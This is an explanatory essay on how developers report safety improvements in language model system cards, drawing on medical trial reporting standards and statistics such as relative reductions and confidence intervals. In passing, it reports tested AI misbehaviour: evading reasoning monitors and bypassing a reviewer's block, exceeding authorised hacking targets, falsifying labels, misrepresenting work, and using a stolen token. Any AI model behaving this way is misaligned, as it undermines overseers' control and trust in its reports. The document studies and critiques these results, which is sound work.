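# Reporting standards for claimed safety improvements in language model releases

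## Safety claims in model releases and the medical precedent

A language model is a program that writes text in response to instructions, and recent ones also operate software for their users. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every few months. With most releases, they publish test results showing how often the model helped with a crime, gave dangerous advice, or did something its user never authorised. These results are the basis for safety claims, which are statements that a released model produces less of some harm than a named or implied alternative, usually the company's previous model.

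A company that claims its new model is safer has usually also written the tests and chosen which results to feature. Drug companies are in much the same position when they report trials of their own products. Medical journals, statisticians and regulators have spent some thirty years working out what a trial report must contain for outsiders to judge it, mostly in response to reports that had misled people. Many of the failures in those reports have counterparts in model releases.

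### Model cards and system cards

The documents that carry the test results originated in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google. They proposed that every trained model come with a page or two describing its intended use, how its developers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for each group because a good average can hide a high error rate for, say, older women. They pointed to a precedent in medicine, where drug trials that enrolled only men had led to overdoses in women. The paper's two examples, a smile detector for photographs and a toxicity classifier for online comments, look small today.

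A model card describes a model, while a system card also covers the product around it, including the filters that block some requests, the instructions the company places ahead of the user's, and the monitoring. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023 and still uses both names. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of these documents, lists a model card for an image classifier and system cards for products such as ChatGPT Images 2.6. But usage is loose. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on an Anthropic release, uses both names for the same kind of document, and the one it discusses is more than 200 pages long.

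Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduces two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A finding that Fable blocks more dangerous biology requests than Mythos would therefore be evidence about the safeguards, not the model.

### The launch post, the summary and the tables

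A safety claim can appear in the launch post, in the summary at the front of the card, or in the card's tables. The launch post is for customers and the press, and its safety results appear among prices and coding scores. The summary is a page or two long and suits people who want the company's position on safety without the methods. Researchers and others who want to check a claim need the body of the card.

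OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, has all of these, and readers can trace one test through them. The test uses ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. For some of the hardest problems, OpenAI planted a second string in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack, so a model that goes after that string is cheating.

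OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that without production safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate post summarising the system card, gives no figure for the test and states only that Astra "is stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 55.4% for Sol and zero for Astra, both at the maximum setting for how long the models reason. The launch post's scores are apparently each model's best at any setting, which probably accounts for the gap between 48% and 55.4%. The card also includes the caveat that readers most need: the test covers two planted services in unusually hard exercises, and a zero there does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

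Here the launch post has more numbers than the summary, so the shortest document is not always the vaguest. But the shorter versions omit the qualifications that accompany the tables. The versions can also diverge after launch. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether the model does what its developer and users intend. The summary inside the card now has a sentence mentioning limitations due to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, but the stand-alone overview lacks that sentence.

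### The parts of a safety claim

Suppose a company releases a model named Larch 2 and announces that it gives 75% fewer harmful answers than Larch 1. The company, the models and the numbers are invented. Behind the sentence there has to be a test, and the test has at least these parts:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| New model | Larch 2, in the version on sale on launch day |
| Comparator (what the new model is measured against) | Larch 1, in its most recent version |
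| Test prompts | 400 requests for help with fraud |
| Configuration | Both models without the product's filters |
| Grader (who or what judges the responses) | A third language model, which reads each response beside the company's policy |
| Outcome | The response breaks the fraud policy |
| Rate | Larch 1: 40 of 400 (10%). Larch 2: 10 of 400 (2.5%) |

The announcement names both models and gives the fall from 40 failures to 10 as a relative reduction, (40 − 10) / 40 = 75%. It replaces "fraud" with the broader "harmful answers" and leaves out the other details of the test, which determine the percentage. With the filters switched on, Larch 1 might fail four times and Larch 2 three times, which is 25% fewer. A stricter grader that also counted partial help might find 100 failures for Larch 1 and 90 for Larch 2, which is 10% fewer. Each figure would be an honest result for the same two models.

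A model's configuration can reverse a safety finding. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, reported results for several configurations of one OpenAI model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant with the product's biological filters disabled rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, while every variant tested with the full production safeguards in the same fortnight refused them. Smaller effects also matter. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own website, where a system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the user's message) contains safety guidance, than through the programming interface with no such prompt.

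OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes an example of configuration changing the size of a safety improvement. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces and counted unintended outcomes, such as an unapproved purchase or a data leak. On the bare models, the rate was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for Astra. When OpenAI added its products' default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy alone closed about 70% of the gap between Sol's bare rate and Astra's. Both comparisons of the models are legitimate, since the bare one isolates the change in the model and the one with the policy is closer to what a customer gets by upgrading.

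Even the name of the comparator can be ambiguous. OpenAI explains in a footnote to the launch post that "GPT-5.6 Sol" refers to the version in its API and its coding and work products, which differs slightly from the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### The forms such claims take

In the best-known early example, OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, according to its internal evaluations. The sentence includes a new model, a comparator and an outcome, but it omits the prompts, the configuration, the grader and both models' rates. Without the rates, readers can't tell whether the reduction was, for example, from 50% to 9% or from 1% to 0.18%. OpenAI plotted the rates as bars in the accompanying technical report, so readers who checked it could estimate them, but most people who repeated the figure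 had only the sentence.

Releases from the second half of 2026 contain a wider range of forms:

- A percentage reduction: in simulated coding work inside the company, GPT-6 Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported in the card.
- A multiple: Astra is "three times less likely" than Sol to misdescribe its own abilities, according to OpenAI's launch post.
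- A pair of rates: malicious instructions hidden in outside content got through within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for Sol, again from OpenAI's card.
- A direction with no number: in a summary passage on election integrity, Anthropic has Claude Opus 5 giving "fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8".
- A bare "safer": Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", in the words of OpenAI's overview.
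- A reported worsening: Claude Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", Anthropic wrote in its card.

The pair of rates is by far the most useful of these. It comes from a test that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan, an outside security company, on 1,810 curated attacks. The card lists the new model, the comparator, the source of the attacks and the number of attempts. Readers can also check the multiple, with some effort, because a table further down the launch post gives 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra on an internal hallucination test, which fits "three times".

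Developers now report fairly often, and in prominent places, that a new model is worse in some respect. One of the seven points in OpenAI's overview was that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the highlights of the GPT-6.2 card, which include four more examples. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had also adjusted what both models refuse after seeing them resist jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) less well. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, gave it credit for reporting the jailbreak result plainly. Such candour is some evidence that a card is more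 than advertising, but it does not supply the missing parts. Phrases such as "less honest under pressure" and "significantly safer" don't tell the reader how large the change is.

### How medicine reformed its trial reports

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to either the treatment under study or a comparison, often a placebo or the standard drug. With enough patients, the groups will resemble each other in age, severity of illness and things nobody thought to measure. A difference in results then comes from the treatment or from luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much of the difference luck could explain.

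Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers name a primary outcome, such as deaths within a year, that will serve as the main test. If they chose it after seeing the results, they could pick an outcome that looked significant only by chance. When a useless drug is tested on twenty independent outcomes, each at the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

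Randomized trials were standard by the 1990s, but many reports still left out how researchers had assigned patients to groups. *Empirical Evidence of Bias* (1995), by Kenneth Schulz and colleagues, examined whether staff enrolling patients in 250 trials could have foreseen the next assignment. A doctor who can foresee it may steer sicker patients away from the new drug. Compared with trials that adequately concealed upcoming assignments, those that did not exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 41% on average. Unclear reporting was also a warning sign, since trials whose reports left the matter unclear exaggerated the effect by 30%.

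The following year a group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. It consists of a checklist of what an article about a randomised trial must contain and a diagram showing how many patients entered, dropped out and reached the final analysis. CONSORT covers how a trial is reported, not how it is conducted, so a bad trial can satisfy every item, but readers will be able to see its flaws. The group revised the checklist in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The current version has 30 items, including where to find the trial's registration, protocol and data.

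Reporting checklists don't help when a trial goes unpublished. In June 2004 the attorney general of New York sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had run at least five studies of the antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents but published only one. The company settled that August. In September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of the leading general journals, announced that its members would reject unregistered trials. For any trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register it publicly before the first patient joined, naming the treatment, the comparison and the primary outcome. Anyone could then compare the plan with the published article, or notice that no article had appeared. In 2007 the United States made registration a legal requirement for many trials and also required results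 to be posted. Compliance with these rules has been patchy.

### How far the comparison carries

The comparison is strongest on incentives. In both fields, a sponsor with money at stake tests its own product, knows all the results, and writes the public account. CONSORT's checklist would apply with little change, since most of the parts in the Larch table closely match items on it. In principle, a developer could also register its main safety test, including the comparator and the outcome, before running it.

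Most model tests have no counterpart to randomisation and hardly need one, because a tester can give both models the same 400 prompts, so neither gets easier cases. In this respect, a model test is better controlled than a drug trial. However, the choice of prompts can still bias the comparison.

Most model tests also measure harm less directly than a heart drug trial, which can count deaths. They count responses that might help someone do damage, or actions in a simulated office. Doctors call such indirect measures surrogate outcomes and have learned to distrust them. In the late 1980s, a large American trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, as intended, also raised the death rate.

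A licensed drug stays the same compound for decades, while new language models can follow one another within weeks. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The cards themselves also change. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had run them with a wrong configuration. The card now gives 64.7 for the version aimed at clinicians, while the launch post gives 63.4, presumably the old value. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release. A registration scheme built for trials that last years would be useless at this pace, and any replacement has to take hours to complete.

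Repeating a language model test is easier than repeating a drug trial. A second drug trial needs new volunteers and often takes years, while someone with the prompts, the grader and access to both models could probably redo many of the tests in a system card within days. It is therefore more reasonable to ask for replication from AI developers than from drug companies. Easy repetition also lets a developer keep testing and adjusting the model until launch day, then publish the last round of results. When SecureBio reported that the early GPT-6.2 variant rarely refused its screening requests, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Testing before release is meant to find and fix such faults. But the perfect score after the repair shows that OpenAI fixed a fault it knew about, and is weak evidence about faults that nobody had looked for.

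## Relative reductions, missing baselines and sampling error

A developer can state the same drop in failures in several ways, and some of them sound much larger than others. Let p₀ be the baseline rate, meaning the share of tests in which the comparator fails, and let p₁ be the new model's failure rate on the same tests. Three measures of the improvement are common:

- absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁, in percentage points
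- relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀
- number needed to treat = 1 / (p₀ − p₁)

The number needed to treat comes from medicine, where it is the number of patients who have to take a drug for one more of them to benefit. For a language model, it is the number of tasks a user would have to move from the old model to the new one to avoid one failure on average.

OpenAI published enough about one of its GPT-6 Astra tests for readers to calculate the baseline rate, the relative reduction and the absolute reduction. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each redo the last step, and ran an automated monitor over the results to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times (0.135% of tasks) and Astra 34 times (0.063%). The relative reduction is 39/73, or 53%. The absolute reduction is 0.072 percentage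 points, or one fewer flag per 1,390 tasks.

In its stand-alone safety overview, OpenAI wrote only that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as Sol on more than 54,000 tasks. Readers can't tell from this whether the flags fell from 20,000 to 10,000 or from 73 to 34. The card gives both counts and describes the behaviour as very rare. It also reports that flags for milder misbehaviour, such as overstating success, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. That is a relative reduction of only 30%, but an absolute reduction of 5.84 points, or one fewer flag per 17 tasks. OpenAI had a good reason to feature the serious flags, since one deleted database can do more damage than many overconfident progress reports. But a user who wants to know how often the new model will behave differently from the old one would learn more from the milder flags.

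A small absolute reduction can still matter at scale. Over a million coding tasks like those of OpenAI's staff, Sol would receive about 1,350 serious flags and Astra about 630. OpenAI cautions that outside customers' tasks differ from its staff's, so these counts may not apply to customer use.

### Success rates and failure rates

A developer can also choose whether to count successes or failures. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Robustness, the share of attacks that the model withstood, "climbed from 96.23% to 99.79%". The sentence doesn't name the model that scored 96.23%, but it is presumably Sol. OpenAI could correctly describe this absolute increase of 3.56 percentage points as 3.7% more successes (3.56 / 96.23) or 94% fewer failures (3.56 / 3.77).

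For attacks, the failure rate is usually more useful than the success rate. A company that faces a thousand such attacks cares how many would get through, which is about 38 with Sol and about two with Astra. When success is rare, counting successes gives the larger percentage change. A model that goes from 10% safe responses to 15% has 50% more successes but only 5.6% fewer failures, so a developer who is free to choose will be tempted to report the larger figure. In the card, OpenAI gave both rates but no percentage change, so readers can calculate either one.

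### A 50% improvement without a baseline

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes an update that helps ChatGPT notice when signs of danger build up gradually. On internal tests with long conversations, safe responses "improved by 50%" in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. On tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The post doesn't give a starting rate for any of the four improvements.

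Arithmetic sets some limits. Let b be the old rate of safe responses. If the 50% is a relative gain, the new rate is 1.5b, and since that can't exceed 100%, b was at most 66.7%. If it means 50 percentage points, the new rate is b + 50, and b was at most 50%. The same steps give limits for the other three figures:

| Reported improvement | Highest possible old rate, if relative | Highest possible old rate, if in points |
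|---|---|---|
| 50%, self-harm, one long conversation | 66.7% | 50% |
| 16%, harm to others, one long conversation | 86.2% | 84% |
| 39%, self-harm, several conversations | 71.9% | 61% |
| 52%, harm to others, several conversations | 65.8% | 48% |

On either reading, the old version failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long self-harm tests. If OpenAI instead meant that unsafe responses halved, there would be no such minimum, since a rise in safe responses from 98% to 99% would qualify. That reading is unlikely because the post explicitly says the figure describes safe responses.

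Readers can't tell from a relative gain of 50% how well the updated version of ChatGPT performs. Its pass rate could have risen from 20% to 30%, which would leave the model failing most of the tests, or from 66% to 99%.

The tests consisted of deliberately difficult cases, so a high failure rate would not mean that ChatGPT mishandled a third of all conversations about suicide. OpenAI may have left out the baseline to prevent that misreading, but it could have printed the rates with a warning that the tests are unusually hard, as it does in its system cards. The post does include a sample size (more than 4,000 evaluations) for a less important result, the quality of the short notes that the system keeps about earlier conversations.

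### What medicine learned about relative figures

In 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that the studies behind the warning had found one case for every 7,000 women on the previous generation of pills and two for every 7,000 on the new ones. The relative increase was 100% and the absolute increase was 1 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill. An estimated 13,000 more abortions followed in England and Wales the next year, which cost the health service about £4–6 million. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of thrombosis than either kind of pill, so some women who stopped taking the pill ended up at greater risk of thrombosis.

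Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people understand risk, believes the absolute figure would have prevented the panic. That is plausible, but the episode can't prove it, because no comparison group of women heard the warning in absolute terms.

Unlike the pill scare, which exaggerated a harm, a safety claim is more likely to exaggerate a benefit. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, a 2007 monograph by Gigerenzer and four colleagues, gives an example. Mammography screening reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%, which means that one fewer woman in 1,000 dies of it. This implies a fall from four deaths to three. Among 150 gynaecologists in a study that Gigerenzer describes, a third did not understand what the 25% meant, and most of those thought that screening would save 250 women in every 1,000.

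Akl and colleagues pooled 35 studies, with 83 comparisons between formats, in *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research. The studies presented the same risk or benefit in different formats to health professionals and members of the public. People found a treatment more persuasive when they saw its relative reduction instead of its absolute reduction, by 0.66 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81). That is roughly enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the group to the top quarter. They also perceived the benefit as larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, though this estimate was less certain (0.03 to 0.79). Professionals were as susceptible to the format as the public, and people understood the two formats about equally well.

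None of these studies measured what people did afterwards, and none involved policymakers, who are among the main readers of system cards. Akl and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate. They also found that people understood the number needed to treat less well than relative or absolute reductions, so "one fewer flag per 1,390 tasks" is probably a poor choice for a headline, though it is useful for planning.

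CONSORT, the checklist for trial reports, calls for both the relative and the absolute reduction. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the example of a trial in which death or continuing dependence on oxygen in newborns fell from 38.2% to 31.9%. The trial's authors reported a risk ratio of 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93), which is a 16% relative reduction, and an absolute reduction of 6.3 points (2.7 to 9.9). From these figures, readers can see how common the outcome was, how much it changed, and how certain the change is.

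Few trial authors comply with the recommendation to report both relative and absolute effects. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* (Rombach, Knight and colleagues, 2020) examined 200 trials published in January 2019 with a yes-or-no main outcome. Of the 198 that reported an analysis, 8% gave both effects with confidence intervals, while 38% gave a p-value but no effect size. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (Hall, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier reviews put compliance between 8% and 20%. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the event rate in each group plus one measure of the effect might be enough. A system card would need only the number of failures and the number of tests for each model, because readers could calculate both reductions from them.

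### Whether relative reductions carry over

Relative figures often carry over from one population to another better than absolute figures do. A drug's absolute benefit depends on how ill its users were to begin with, but a drug that halves the risk in one population often comes close to halving it in another. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of CONSORT, therefore recommends relative figures for generalising to other settings, but warns that on their own they overstate the effect when the outcome is rare.

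Drug trials and other medical research provide good evidence for this. In *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses, each of which combined several studies of one question, and calculated what share of the variation between studies went beyond chance. That share was noticeably higher for absolute differences than for relative ones in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and noticeably lower in only 10 to 15%. The measure is unreliable when studies are few or events are rare, and Zhao and colleagues describe their result as supporting evidence only.

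If the same were true of language models, relative figures would be very useful. Developers build their tests from hard cases, so ordinary users will not experience the absolute reduction measured on a test. But a developer who knew that a new model cut failures by 60% on every kind of test could apply the 60% to the failure rate in real use. The card for GPT-6 Astra compares the same two models on many tests, which allows a rough check of whether the relative reduction stays constant. One of the tests is by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and measures how often a model falsifies data labels in a simulated research task.

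| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder flags, coding tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% | 5.84 points | 30% |
| Serious flags, coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 0.072 points | 53% |
| Unintended outcomes in simulated offices, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 points | 63% |
| Working around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% | 45 points | 70% |
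| Unintended outcomes in simulated offices, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 points | 82% |
| Falsified labels in Apollo's task | 36% | 0.17% | 35.8 points | 99.5% |

The relative reductions run from 30% to 99.5%, so there is no single percentage by which Astra is safer than Sol. The two rows on simulated offices are a fairer check of the medical argument because they differ only in whether the model had the confirmation policy. With the policy in place, the absolute reduction shrank by two thirds and the relative reduction by about a quarter, so the relative figure carried over better, but not very well. For unauthorised transactions alone, the relative reduction fell from 82% to 42%.

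### How much of a difference could be luck

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and help with it the next time. The prompts in a test are also a small selection from everything users might ask. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller of Anthropic (2024), shows how to estimate the combined error from both sources by treating the prompts as a random draw from a much larger imaginary collection. With n independent prompts and a failure rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. Larch 2, the invented model that failed on 10 of 400 fraud prompts, has a failure rate of 2.5% and an interval from about 1% to 4%.

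To calculate the interval for a relative reduction, statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. If the models fail a and b times on n prompts each, the standard error of that logarithm is √(1/a + 1/b − 2/n). For the serious flags in OpenAI's coding tasks, it is √(1/34 + 1/73 − 2/54,218), or 0.208. The ratio of Astra's rate to Sol's is 0.466, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.70, so the relative reduction is between 30% and 69%. For Larch 2, the interval around the announced 75% reduction runs from 51% to 87%.

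The interval for the coding tasks is wide, even with 54,218 tasks, because its width depends almost entirely on the number of flags, which was only 107. OpenAI also reported that serious flags fell by about 57% among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned being in a test. The difference between 53% and 57% is too small to interpret given this much uncertainty.

Both intervals assume that failures are independent, which is often wrong. Test writers tend to produce prompts in related groups, called clusters, such as ten rewordings of one fraud request or one scenario in several languages. A model that fails on one prompt in a cluster will probably fail on others. When Miller allowed for clusters in a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores were three times as large as when the questions were treated as independent. This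 is equivalent to the test having a ninth as many questions. On school mathematics problems translated into many languages, the standard errors were almost twice as large.

OpenAI's coding tasks could have the same problem, since several of them may come from one engineer or one project. If serious flags tended to come in groups of four, from similar tasks, and the two models' groups were unrelated, the standard error would double. The interval for the relative reduction would then run from 79% fewer flags to 5% more, and the data would no longer rule out that Astra is no better than Sol. Flags this rare may well be more scattered than that, but readers can't tell unless OpenAI reports how they were distributed.

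An analyst can get a somewhat more precise estimate by comparing the two models prompt by prompt. If the same prompts are hard for both models, a sample with too many hard prompts raises both failure rates, and much of that error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Larch's failure rate fell by 7.5 points, and without pairing, the interval for that fall is 4.2 to 10.8 points. If all ten of Larch 2's failures were on prompts that Larch 1 also failed, pairing narrows the interval to 4.9 to 10.1. OpenAI used the same coding tasks for both models, so pairing could narrow its interval too, but the calculation requires the number of tasks on which both models were flagged.

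Even developers who publish intervals often publish the wrong ones for judging an improvement. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* lists a common error in trials, which is to report a separate interval for each group but none for the difference between them. OpenAI's table of jailbreak results likewise gives an interval for each model's refusal rate but none for the difference between models.

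How many times a tester should repeat each prompt depends on how much the model's responses vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when only the random seed, the number that initializes the random choices, was changed. The mean flip rate was 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8% at a temperature of zero. Higher temperatures make the model's word choice more random. A tester who runs each prompt once can therefore record a model as safe on a prompt it would fail on the next try.

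*The Instability of Safety* recommends a temperature of zero for safety-critical uses, because the model behaves most consistently at that setting. But lowering the temperature just to make test results less noisy is a mistake. Miller points out that it changes the behaviour under study, and can even increase the variance between prompts by turning every borderline case into a definite pass or fail. If customers will use the model at a temperature of 1.0, testers should use 1.0 too and sample several answers to each prompt.

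Repeated answers, however, can remove only part of the variance. In Miller's worked example, where prompts range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per prompt instead of one cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of prompts, and only more prompts will reduce it.

These methods are neither new nor difficult. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library that pairs models by prompt, accounts for clusters, and corrects for multiple comparisons, and notes that every routine in the library is decades old.

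Corrections for multiple comparisons matter because system cards contain many results. OpenAI sorted the misbehaviour in its coding tasks into 11 categories. If the categories were independent, two equally safe models would have a 43% chance of differing significantly in at least one of them at the usual 5% threshold. The simplest correction is to divide that threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.45% for each category here. In one category, searching for credentials, Astra drew more flags than Sol. That could be chance, but OpenAI's examples of serious flags include Astra extracting a secret token from a running service and using it to read Slack messages, so readers should probably take the increase seriously.

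On a different test, of disallowed requests that combine text and images, OpenAI wrote that Astra mostly did better than Sol and that its worse result on hate "is not statistically significant". The sentence mentions significance only for the worse result, and in a small test even a large worsening can fail to reach significance. A confidence interval for the difference would show how large a worsening is still consistent with the data.

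### Zero failures

The usual formulas give misleading results when a model never fails during a test. If the observed failure rate is zero, the standard error is also zero, which would imply perfect certainty, and the relative reduction is 100% regardless of the number of runs.

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives a simple upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. For 300 runs without a failure, the limit is about 1%.

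Apollo's label test, reported in OpenAI's card, is a good example of how to use the rule. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. Apollo then ran the task 20,000 more times with prompts that explained the harm false labels would cause, and Astra falsified none. The upper limit is 3/20,000, or 0.015%, less than a tenth of the 0.17% in the ordinary runs, so the explanation almost certainly lowered the rate. But the limit applies only to this task with these prompts, because a tester learns very little about other scenarios by repeating one 20,000 times. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, since the testing lasted three days and the model often recognised that it was being tested.

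Readers can't apply the rule without a sample size. OpenAI tested both models just after an automated reviewer had blocked one of their actions. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, while Astra, according to the card, "made no attempts to bypass the monitor". The text does not give the number of runs. Astra's limit would be 5% with 60 runs, in which case it might be no better than Sol, but 0.1% with 3,000. Sol also exploited a fault in the reviewer's setup in 0.3% of runs, which implies at least 286 runs, because a single case in fewer would round to more than 0.3%. If Astra had as many, its limit is about 1%.

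Showing that a model has improved takes far fewer failure-free runs than showing that its failure rate is close to zero. In another of OpenAI's tests, the models came across a message board with instructions to take actions such as disclosing private information. Sol followed them 52% of the time and Astra never did. Five independent runs without a failure would be enough to make a rate as high as Sol's implausible for Astra, but Astra's true failure rate could still be almost one in two.

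OpenAI measured several more rates of zero in the simulated offices, and one of them looks like luck. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs without the confirmation policy and in 0.3% with it. A policy that tells the model to ask permission is unlikely to have caused disruptions, so Astra's true rate without the policy was probably above zero as well.

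## The earlier model and the test prompts used for comparison

The developer chooses the older model, the settings for both models and the prompts. Any of these choices can change the size of an improvement or turn it into a decline, so a comparison can be unfair even when the sample is large enough to rule out luck.

### Which older model

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are sets of long, difficult conversations modelled on real use. OpenAI scores them by the safe completion rate, which is the share of responses that break none of its safety policies. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI printed the rates of four models from the same line on requests involving violent crime. GPT-5.5 Instant failed 6.6% of the time, which is better or worse depending on the comparator:

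| Comparator | Its failure rate | GPT-5.5 Instant in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7.9% | 16% fewer failures |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 4.1% | 61% more failures |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 7.5% | 12% fewer failures |

If a company compares each release only with the previous one, small gains can follow a large loss and readers will see mostly good news. OpenAI avoided this by reporting all four rates. Some of the differences may be noise, since OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3 Instant's decline in this category had low statistical significance (*GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, 2026).

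GPT-6 Astra's results also depend on which model it is compared with. On a test of harmful cybersecurity requests in ordinary chat, OpenAI reports failure rates of 7.2% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 1.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Astra therefore has 58% fewer failures than the older model and 76% more than the newer one. In the simulated offices, OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a sister model of Sol. With the confirmation policy on, Astra had 63% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol but 47% fewer than Terra, and 42% fewer unauthorised transactions than Sol but only 7% fewer than Terra. A business that now uses Terra would gain much less from upgrading than the headline comparison with Sol suggests.

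After choosing an earlier model, the developer has to choose a version of it. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant between August and October 2025 and based its October claim about sensitive conversations on a comparison of those two versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Instant with both. The new model beat the August version on every Production Benchmark but did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. An announcement that named only "GPT-5 Instant" as the earlier model could have been based on either comparison.

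OpenAI now states in its cards that figures for older models may come from later versions than those first released. A customer deciding whether to upgrade today needs a comparison with the latest version of the old model, but measuring how much safer models have become since last year requires the version sold last year. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test sets change. To show both comparisons, a developer has to run last year's version again on the current tests.

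The choice of earlier model sometimes depends on what the evaluator can access. When Apollo Research measured how often Astra mentioned being tested, it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it could not read the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Settings and safeguards

In the text of Astra's card, OpenAI quotes most of its alignment results at maximum reasoning effort. At that setting, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. But OpenAI found the largest reductions in factual errors at very low effort. A developer who reports only one setting can pick the one with the widest gap between models, and customers who use another setting may see a smaller difference.

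Two models run at the same setting, such as maximum effort, may still reason for very different lengths. On ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-6 Sol succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when the two produced similar amounts of text. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum success rate, 30.3% against 22.1%, by producing far more text. Which model ranks as better at hacking therefore depends on whether the tester compares them at similar output lengths or at their highest scores.

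OpenAI ran its deception tests without the system prompt instructions that all its products include to discourage deception. The fourfold difference in misrepresentation was therefore measured without those instructions, and people who use the models through ChatGPT will probably see a smaller absolute difference.

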